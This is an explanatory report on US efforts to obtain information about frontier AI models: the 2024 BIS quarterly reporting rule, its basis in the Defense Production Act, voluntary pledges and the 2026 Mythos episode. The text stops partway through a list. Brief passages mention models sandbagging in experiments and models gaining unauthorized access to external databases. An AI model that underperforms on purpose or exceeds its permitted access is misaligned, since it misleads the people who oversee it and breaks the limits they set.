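# Government information-gathering about frontier AI models: the US reporting rule proposed in 2024 and what followed

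## Why governments want information about the most capable models

Governments use laws, agreements and tests to learn what the developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, are building, what those models can do and how well the companies guard them. A few companies hold most of this information. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have required developers to report to it every quarter. Other governments, including California, New York and the European Union, have written their own reporting requirements.

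A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers produce it by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers, called model weights. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations needed to adjust the weights, which is so large that people write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or automated systems attack a model to find out how it fails and what dangerous things it can do.

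Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks. Few organizations can afford that, and independent researchers cannot repeat the work to check it.

### The information gap

A developer knows what data went into a model, what went wrong during training, how the model scored on internal tests and who can access the weights. Officials mostly see the product only when it is released, plus whatever the company chooses to publish. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets, competition and security, but withholding it can also hide, for instance, the use of unlicensed data.

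The public first learned of Claude Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, in late March 2026, when a misconfigured content system exposed internal documents, according to *The Zero-Day Monster* in the newsletter aicentral. Anthropic then reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. The company said this ability came from general gains in coding and reasoning, and that it had not trained the model specifically for security. An official who saw only a list of what Anthropic was training Mythos to do would therefore have had no hint of this ability.

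Companies also run systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in regulating these systems. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity before compelling disclosure. But whether the law covers an internal model depends on its training compute, capabilities and use, which the regulator has no power to ask about until it has established coverage. Requiring developers to identify themselves avoids this problem, provided they comply.

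In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation or road traffic. Otherwise, they predicted, the information gap would widen and new deployments would surprise policymakers into "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking." They proposed that officials follow published research and benchmarks (standard tests of performance) and try out products already on the market. They specified in a footnote that they were not proposing privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. This kind of monitoring cannot cover models that companies have not released, and later proposals call for much of the access that the footnote excluded.

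### What officials would do with the information

The most urgent use of this information is early warning. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the worst case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists. Anthropic chose to warn officials about its model Mythos. It said it had discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials before the limited release of April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*.

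A warning about a model's capabilities is of little use unless somebody acts on it. On April 7 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks to make sure they were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models. US intelligence agencies also worked with Anthropic to test the government's own computers with the model. An unnamed official told reporters that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into" almost all of the classified systems. The official cautioned that finding a vulnerability within hours does not mean exploiting it in that time.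 Even by the official's account, the agencies learned of weaknesses that they could then fix.

Lawmakers need the information for the slower work of writing rules that fit the technology. Several laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. But developers can now also improve a model's answers by spending more compute when it runs, and a threshold that counts only training compute may miss those improvements. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give the older example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which failed to address foundation models, the broad models on which most current AI products are built. Yet if lawmakers wait for better evidence before writing rules, the harm may come first. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, read California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to escape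 this dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. Researchers want the evidence too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a call for reporting infrastructure that would collect it from developers.

Officials also want to check what companies claim. In early 2026, OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until its safeguards met a matching standard. Internal tests determine whether a model has reached that level, so an outsider cannot tell whether the commitment applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify that evidence.

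### Four channels

Voluntary sharing can be fast, and companies can pass on information that no official would have thought to ask for. But when a company shares nothing, the agency cannot tell whether it has nothing to report or prefers not to report it.

Periodic reports are due on fixed dates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They can cover plans, such as a large training run due to start in the next six months, and models that only the company's staff use. For those models, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. However, a report can be out of date a week after filing, and it cannot include what the developer does not know. In experiments, some models have performed worse on tests than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, so a company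 could honestly report a reassuring score for a dangerous model.

Incident reports cover harmful or dangerous events and catch some of the problems that tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Real use exposes that kind of fault. But an incident report comes only after the event, and only if someone notices the event and recognizes the model's role. Many collections also omit near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports by 2024, all of tangible harms from deployed systems.

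Counting incidents is a poor way to measure risk. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points to a lack of systematic data on how common and severe the harms are, and to press attention that shifts from topic to topic. An increase in reports may only reflect more interest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also raises the possibility that asking for everything would cause reporting fatigue. Still, the incidents are no longer hypothetical. Ziosi and colleagues note that models gained unauthorized access to external databases in the year to November 2026.

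Officials who test a model directly don't have to rely on the company's account of it. The agencies learned from the Mythos exercise how secure their own classified systems were, which no developer's report could have told them. However, a test covers only one version of a model on one set of tasks, and it doesn't show what the next training run will produce or how well the developer protects the model's weights. Testing also requires access to the model, which officials can lose. The National Security Agency lost its access to Mythos in June 2026 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

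### The scheme of Kolt and colleagues

The fullest early design for a reporting system came from Kolt and colleagues, who worked at universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer. They wanted reporting to make risks known, push developers toward safer practices and give policymakers enough information to respond. Their main proposal was to send different information to different recipients.

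| Category | What developers would report | Who would receive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, compute, data, training methods, present and expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests and red-teaming, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
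| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, security standards, screening of staff and customers, cases where procedures failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

For example, a developer would give its list of the biology papers and datasets used in training only to the government, while all three groups would receive its tests of whether the model can explain how to acquire or synthesize a pandemic pathogen. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is blurry, since a new technique for making a model follow its instructions is both a safety measure and a commercially valuable capability.

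Under the scheme, independent experts from academia and civil society would receive the safety information and advise developers and officials, including on which information the government should request. They would come from fields where government has little expertise. For example, an agency may employ nobody who can judge a virology result. The experts would also need to be used to looking for vulnerabilities and able to keep the information confidential.

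Other developers receive information only if they contribute it. This stops free-riding, but the incentive to contribute seems weakest where reports matter most, because a company well ahead of its rivals has the least to learn from them. For a voluntary version, the paper suggests a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages as they participate in good faith. A mandatory version would rely on penalties for misreporting, protection from liability for what companies disclose, and funding for the agencies that must read it. The proposal is untested, and the paper leaves open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model crosses a capability threshold.

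### The case against

A critic can accept that the information gap exists and still oppose a reporting rule. The paperwork is the smaller burden. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought the BIS proposal would require little more than an email or two every few months. The larger problem may be that the rule discourages testing. If a company must report every bad result, and those results may later surface in a lawsuit, it has a reason to look less hard for them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this risk. At worst, a reporting duty would leave everyone, including the developer, knowing less.

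The reports would also be worth stealing, because together they would show which models can help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a pathogen, which safeguards failed and how each company protects its model weights. Spies could try to get all of this from one agency instead of having to break into several companies.

It is also unclear whether the agency could interpret the information it collected. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and test scores are poor predictors of how a model behaves in real use, so officials could receive accurate numbers and be wrongly reassured by them. Bullock replies that agencies learn what to collect and how to interpret it by collecting. That is plausible, but the companies would bear the cost and the risk of leaks while the agency learned.

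The strongest objection is that information leads to control. Advocates hardly deny this. *The Closing Window* recommends tracking capabilities so that governments know when to restrain development, and Whittlestone and Clark cite the adage that "information is power." Critics can also point to events in 2026. After the April warning, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were taking every step they could, including having Anthropic hold back the public release until they had clarified everything (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*). Anthropic had itself announced that it would not release the model widely, so it is unclear who made the decision. In June the administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals off its newest models, and Anthropic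 disabled the models for every customer.

None of that required a reporting law. A government can act bluntly when it has little information, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that it had done so, writing that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Better information might have led to a narrower order, but a company that has watched this happen has good reason to volunteer as little as possible.

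### The pledges of 2023

The United States had already tried a voluntary approach. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Bullock objected in 2024 that such pledges are unenforceable and commit a company to sharing only what it wants, when it wants.

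Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later measured the problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. The 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

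A zero means the researchers found no public proof. Most commitments did not require any, a company may have security reasons for keeping quiet about its defenses, and some signatories hardly develop models. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that security was lax, but good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether it was. Wang and colleagues blame the commitments' often vague wording and the lack of any way to monitor what the companies did.

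A newer set of pledges, the AI accord between the Trump administration and six companies, fixes some of these weaknesses. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. These deadlines are firmer than anything in the 2023 text. However, the companies still choose the auditor, and the milestones the White House announced do not include a report to the government.

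## The 2023 executive order and the use of the Defense Production Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the first companies made their pledges to the White House. To compel some of the same information, section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of the most powerful models and from owners of computing clusters large enough to train them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War, and critics soon argued that the president was stretching the statute.

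### What Commerce had to collect

The order covered "dual-use foundation models." These models have at least tens of billions of parameters, learn from broad data, generally without human labels, and work in many contexts. They also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. When BIS proposed its reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), its examples of such tasks included automating powerful cyberattacks and making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a developer that had trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens would still have to report.

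Commerce had to obtain from developers:

- any current or planned training of such models, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company did to improve them.

BIS listed a fourth category in its notice, "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security, but a few lines later it referred to only three obligations. The discrepancy matters because the fourth category has no obvious limit.

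The reporting duty was continuous and extended to companies that showed an intent to develop such a model, so Commerce could learn of a training run before it began. Anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. These reports would show officials where models could be trained, even if some of the clusters' owners might never train one themselves.

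In practice, training compute determined which models the reporting requirement covered. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and directed Commerce to update these conditions as the technology changed. Almost a year later, BIS wrote that the general threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," so the reports would mostly concern models that did not exist yet.

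### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described this mandate as chief among the order's 90-day goals. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The survey collected the information that section 4.2 called for.

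The companies had agreed to categories for their safety tests, but they did not yet have to follow a common standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, was still due to write one. Without it, two developers could both report testing for cyberattack abilities and mean quite different things.

BIS revealed almost nothing about the companies' answers when it proposed the rule that September. It did not name the companies or describe what they had reported, and section 705 of the DPA generally forbids it to publish what companies submit. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, a wide range given that it had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. It cited a public count by the research group Epoch to support its statement that hardly any model in use exceeded the threshold.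 BIS may have kept the numbers vague to protect the companies. Outsiders cannot tell from the notice whether the companies answered fully or whether their answers changed any official's decision.

### How the power reached BIS

A federal agency normally needs authority from an act of Congress to demand anything of private companies. An executive order can direct the agency to use that authority but cannot create it.

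Three titles of the DPA remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders for the national defense. Title III provides loans, purchases and other support to expand production. Title VII, which includes section 705, contains general provisions, including the power to obtain information from businesses.

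Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He may require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from any person, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the DPA. Congress specified that he may use this authority for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The president delegated the authority to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, and the department re-delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

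The scope of the power depends largely on the meaning of "national defense." The statutory definition covers military and energy production, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity." It does not mention AI. BIS also cited a passage in the DPA stating that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defense.

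BIS therefore had to explain why a company's safety tests matter to the industries that supply the country's defense. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI, so officials need to know how many companies are building the new models and whether to stimulate more development. It also argued that defense products containing an unreliable model could cause deadly accidents, and that hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model with weak protection. Adversaries could also use the models to develop weapons, BIS said, and industry has to be ready for that.

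Industrial surveys commonly ask for facts such as the number of developers. Whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon is a less natural question for such a survey, because the answer mainly concerns a danger to the public and reveals little about what American factories and software firms can produce. BIS replied that such results would show whether the government should invest in countermeasures or in better protection against theft.

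The White House AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, had described the purpose more simply, telling Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public." His account is compatible with the defense rationale, since the same test result can inform both a military commander and a consumer regulator. But his remark would have been the natural starting point for anyone arguing that the defense rationale was a pretext.

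### From single surveys to indefinite reporting

The government regularly used the information power long before 2023. According to Bullock, the usual result is an "industrial base assessment," for which officials survey a defense-relevant industry once, over a limited period, and write a long document. BIS assessed the AI industry in 1994.

BIS planned to put its quarterly AI reports under the paperwork approval it already had for its surveys. A federal agency needs such an approval before it can penalize anyone for ignoring a questionnaire. Most of the surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending, and some add a few non-standard questions for the agency that requested the study. The AI reports, however, would consist largely of questions about red-teaming and the security of model weights, which were not among the usual topics.

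BIS sent out the January 2024 survey only once, as it had the older assessments. The proposed rule instead called for companies to report every quarter, with no end date. BIS wanted "the most accurate, up-to-date information when making policy decisions," which a single study of a fast-moving industry cannot provide for long. Bullock notes that under such a system, both the questions and the uses of the answers could change over time. Companies with a permanent duty to report have to trust that future questions will still concern the national defense, whereas a one-off survey shows them roughly what the government wants to find out.

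### The argument that this was an emergency statute

Several prominent Republican officials called the order's use of the DPA unlawful in the months after Biden signed it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, made this argument to BIS in a comment on the proposed rule, which Bullock treats as representative. The foundation argued that the DPA is an emergency statute that the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes not directly related to defense production.

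The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued that concerns about broad "societal harms," including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the order, while the authority for testing and reporting came from a Cold War defense law. Section 4.2 itself is about security, which weakens this argument. But BIS's proposed definition of red-teaming includes the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs," so a developer's test results could have covered much more than weapons and cyberattacks.

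Concern about peacetime surveys is much older than the AI order. When President George H. W. Bush signed a bill renewing the DPA in 1992, he objected to using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime. He said it would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark is legal evidence against the critics' position, because he evidently thought the section could permit such collection. BIS assessed the AI industry two years later, also in peacetime.

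In a 2021 paper on the DPA, Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted that using section 705 to question private AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy." But he also wrote that the section "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong."

Bullock agrees with Baker on the law. He finds nothing in the DPA that stops a survey from being continuous or that confines the statute to increasing defense production. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defense, which now includes the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have also used the DPA for decades for purposes other than increasing defense production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking acquisitions that would have given Chinese companies stakes in American semiconductor firms. Bullock concludes that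 critics can reasonably call the reporting requirement bad policy but would struggle to show it was illegal.

His argument from the text is stronger than his argument from past use. The natural gas and semiconductor cases involved other powers in the DPA, so they show how broadly presidents have read the statute as a whole and only indirectly support a broad reading of section 705. Past uses also don't make a new one lawful if they were themselves doubtful, and some critics object to them. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned the DPA into a general-purpose economic tool under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense."

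The objection about emergencies is weak on the text of section 705. The passage BIS relied on does not require a war or crisis, and it expressly provides for industry studies, which make most sense before a crisis. The objection about purpose is stronger. Section 705 covers information for administering the DPA, so it would not cover a question with no plausible connection to defense, infrastructure or homeland security. Most of what section 4.2 required has such a connection, but open-ended questions about "safety and reliability" might not always have one.

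A court could have decided any of this only if someone sued. Bullock thought that probably only a developer subject to the requirements could sue, and none seemed willing. Anthropic and OpenAI asked BIS for changes but did not dispute that it could require regular reports.

### Recent limits on agency power

Two Supreme Court decisions have made broad readings of old statutes riskier for agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the practice of judges deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Bullock's article discusses neither decision.

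After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently what "national defense" covers, and BIS could not win merely by showing that its reading was reasonable. But the Court also recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately gives the executive discretion, and words such as "appropriate" and "in his discretion" are strong signs of that. The dispute would probably be over particular questions, such as whether a test for self-replication provides any information about the defense industry. BIS might lose on some of them and keep the rest.

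The principle in *West Virginia v. EPA* would probably matter less. BIS estimated that the reports would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and an information demand of that size is hard to describe as a decision of vast economic significance. The proposal also gave BIS no power to stop a training run or a release. The principle would matter more if an agency tried to use section 705 as a licensing system. Buchanan had said that companies "need to meet that bar" of safety before release, but the power to request information does not let an agency enforce that requirement.

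### Whether the government could do it again

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. A six-year extension ran out on September 30, 2025, and most of the government's authorities under the DPA lapsed that day, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. Four provisions are permanent, but section 705, the authority for BIS's proposed reporting rule, is not among them. Under the proposed schedule, developers would have owed a quarterly notification on October 15, when section 705 was not in force.

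Congress revived the DPA in November 2025, first until January 30, 2026 and then, through the annual defense bill, until September 30. In summer 2026, it used a stopgap spending bill to extend the act to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists the DPA among the laws in the package. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

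In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap into late March but had not agreed on one, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). An extension of government funding would renew the DPA only if Congress included the statute again, as it did in September.

As long as section 705 of the DPA remains in force, it could very probably support another survey like the one in January 2024. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction to question AI developers. But the power to question them comes from the DPA, and Commerce's authority to use that power comes from a separate 2012 order. BIS could send a one-off questionnaire without a new statute, and in 2024 it needed less than three months to do so. Permanent quarterly reporting would require a new rule or repeated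 surveys, and either could stop if Congress let the DPA expire.

BIS still does this kind of work. In November 2026, it and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to using additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in defense production, Newsroom America reported. A survey of about a dozen AI developers would be much smaller.

The Trump administration would also find it awkward to argue that the DPA has nothing to do with AI. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic give up restrictions on how people can use its Claude models. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that he probably meant Title I, under which the government can compel companies to act, and called this an "enormous escalation" from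 Biden's requests for information. It added that Biden's precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that the DPA does not cover AI, though it does not make every demand lawful. A company that lost that argument over Title I would have little hope of using it to resist a request for information.

Congress may change the terms when it next renews the DPA for longer than a few months. In April 2026, the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 for a bill to do that. The bill would expand the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. That would make it easier to justify asking developers whether their models can help someone create a pathogen. The bill would also let more officials collect information, including on federal agencies' own strategies for using the DPA.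 Neither change would explicitly authorize AI reporting, which Bullock thought Congress would ideally do.

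## What the proposed rule would have required, and of whom

BIS announced its proposal on September 9, 2024 and took comments until October 11. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described a duty for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers." The proposed rule, a new section 702.7 in the regulations on industrial surveys, names no companies. It would have applied to any US person, as the rule defined the term, who trained a large enough model or obtained a large enough computing cluster. That person would have had to notify BIS and then answer its questions.

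### Who would have had to report

The Federal Register text calls those under this duty "covered U.S. persons." They include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, organizations formed under US law along with their foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. A "company" need not seek profit, so a university or an informal research group could qualify. A foreign developer with no American entity would apparently not be covered, even if it trained its model in a rented Texas data center. In that case, BIS would learn about the hardware from its US owner but might learn nothing about the model.

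Few of these people could afford to cross the thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and leaving out staff and experiments. BIS described all the companies in its estimate of zero to 15 as well-resourced.

A covered person would have to report on engaging in either of two "applicable activities," or planning to do so within six months:

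- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that links its machines at more than 300 gigabits per second and has a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

The proposed regulation would have required reporting for "any AI model training run" over the threshold, so an enormous weather model would have counted too. But in its request for comments, BIS wrote as if only dual-use foundation models would trigger this duty. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which had a lower threshold.

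### Working out whether a developer crosses the line

Developers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens it learns from, and then by six. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The six is a rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

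Suppose a company plans a model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The run exceeds the threshold by a fifth, so the company must notify BIS. This result depends on how the rule counts operations. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one combined step, and BIS specified that each such step counts as two operations. A company that counted each step once would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that it had nothing to report.

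The cluster threshold works in a similar way, except that it measures speed. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, a cluster needs 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a training run never reaches the theoretical peak. At 40% utilization, the time needed for 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

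The company's planned model would take about 35 days to train on the same hardware. A cluster with a quarter as many chips could perform 10^26 operations in just under four months, and its owner would not have had to report it. BIS's list of clusters would therefore have left out some that could train a reportable model, although a developer using one would still have had to report the training run.

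The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Heim and Koessler give the speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits, so a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s. Chips usually run about twice as fast when they use half as many bits. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits would therefore perform about 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits, and 50,000 of them would be enough.

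The rule does not specify how many bits to assume. An owner of 60,000 of these newer chips could calculate a peak of 6 × 10^19 at 16 bits and report nothing, or 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits and report the cluster. BIS limited the calculation to performance "for AI training," which presumably excludes formats too coarse for that purpose, and it excluded sparsity, a shortcut in which chips skip some of the arithmetic. But developers can train at different precisions, so even a careful owner might not know which figure BIS wanted.

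### From the first notice to the last

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and in March the company decided to start its 1.2 × 10^26 run on June 1. The timetable could have gone like this:

- April 15: the company emails BIS a notice of all applicable activities it plans before October 15.
- April 25: BIS sends its questions, for which the rule sets no deadline. The company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them, until May 25.
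- June 2: BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete. A corrected version is due in 14 days, and BIS can keep sending it back until it is complete.
- June 20: BIS asks the company to clarify an answer. It has seven days to reply, though it can request more time. The rule mentions extensions only for these clarifications.
- July 15: the next quarterly notice is due, covering plans until January 15, 2026.

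A training run on a cluster at the reporting threshold would have been almost over by the time the company had clarified its answers to BIS. Even if the answers had come sooner, BIS could not have delayed the run.

Companies would have filed notices four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice would cover activities planned for the next six months, so a company that planned early enough would report a training run twice before starting it. It is less clear whether a company would have to report a run it decided on and completed between two notices. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that companies would report activities from the past quarter as well as planned ones, but the operative text requires them to identify only what they plan for the next six months. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*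 asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports to include prior activities and an overview of each company's safety practices. It also called for companies to disclose unforeseen model behavior within a week of discovering it.

For the seven quarters after a notice, a company with no applicable activities would have had to email BIS to affirm this each quarter, so BIS would not have had to guess what a company's silence meant. If the company in the example had done nothing further after April 2025, it would have sent its last affirmation in January 2027.

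The proposed rule was less clear about what a company had to report if its model was finished but still in use. BIS wrote in its introduction that companies with no changes since their last report could send a simple notification, but the regulation itself contained no such option. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked for one in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). The rule was also unclear about clusters. Biden's order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the proposed rule covered "coming into possession" of one, which sounds like a single event. An owner who had built a cluster years earlier could argue that it had nothing to report.

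### What BIS would have asked

The proposed rule contains no questionnaire, but it would have required BIS's questions to cover the three subjects from Biden's order (training, model weights and red-teaming). It also lists the open-ended "other information" as a fourth mandatory topic, which settles the inconsistency in BIS's introduction. BIS could have asked about further topics.

All four topics concern models. The order had also told Commerce to collect the location and total computing power of each large cluster, but neither appears in the list. BIS would have had to use its freedom to add topics to ask a cloud provider where its machines were.

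The rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model contains no compute threshold. BIS had to ask a reporting company about "any ongoing or planned activities" involving such models, so it could arguably have asked about a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations, as long as the company had reported another run or a cluster. The company would have had some grounds to object, because BIS also wrote that it intended the requirements for models that met its technical conditions. If BIS could have asked about smaller models, compute would mainly have determined which companies it questioned, and it could then have learned about those companies' smaller models too.

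### How much work it would have been

BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. The software and information trade association SIIA (2024) and CCIA both divided that total by 15 companies to get about 333 hours each, or roughly 83 hours a quarter, which is two working weeks for one person.

Both groups called the estimate too low, and CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. They asked for reports once or twice a year instead. They may well be right about the hours, since a full answer could involve security staff, testing teams and lawyers, and BIS had not yet published the questions. But neither group offered its own estimate.

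Complying would cost little compared with training, even if BIS's estimate of the hours were much too low. A company that needed ten times the estimated hours and paid $300 for each would spend about $1 million a year. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, the computing for one training run at the threshold would cost around 70 times as much. The greater burden might be on the few employees who understand the test results well enough to explain them, because they would have to answer BIS's questions while preparing the next release.

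SIIA also worried about start-ups. Very few can spend $70 million on one training run, but the price will fall. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost under $20 million in 2029, and the rule would reach smaller companies unless BIS raised the threshold.

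The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* raised a different complaint about open-source projects, that nobody may clearly own or possess a model built together by volunteers in several countries. That is true of many projects, but a group of volunteers would struggle to pay for 10^26 operations. The question about protecting weights also fits open models badly, because a developer that has published its weights has nothing left to protect from theft.

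### What counts as training compute

The formula of six times parameters times tokens estimates the computation for one pass through the data, but developers do much more than that. The rule defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power." This includes fine-tuning, the later and usually smaller rounds of training that adjust how a model behaves. The text does not specify whether the rounds count together as a single run.

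For example, a developer might spend 9 × 10^25 operations on the main training run and 15% of its total compute on fine-tuning and other later training, for a total of about 1.06 × 10^26 operations. The developer would have to report only if BIS added the stages together instead of treating each as a separate run. CCIA called the definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that did not count.

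In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That advice dated quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported that industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of the total, and many expected the share to grow. They list other cases that a legal definition would have to settle:

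- A developer uses one model to write training data for another. Does the compute spent on writing it count?
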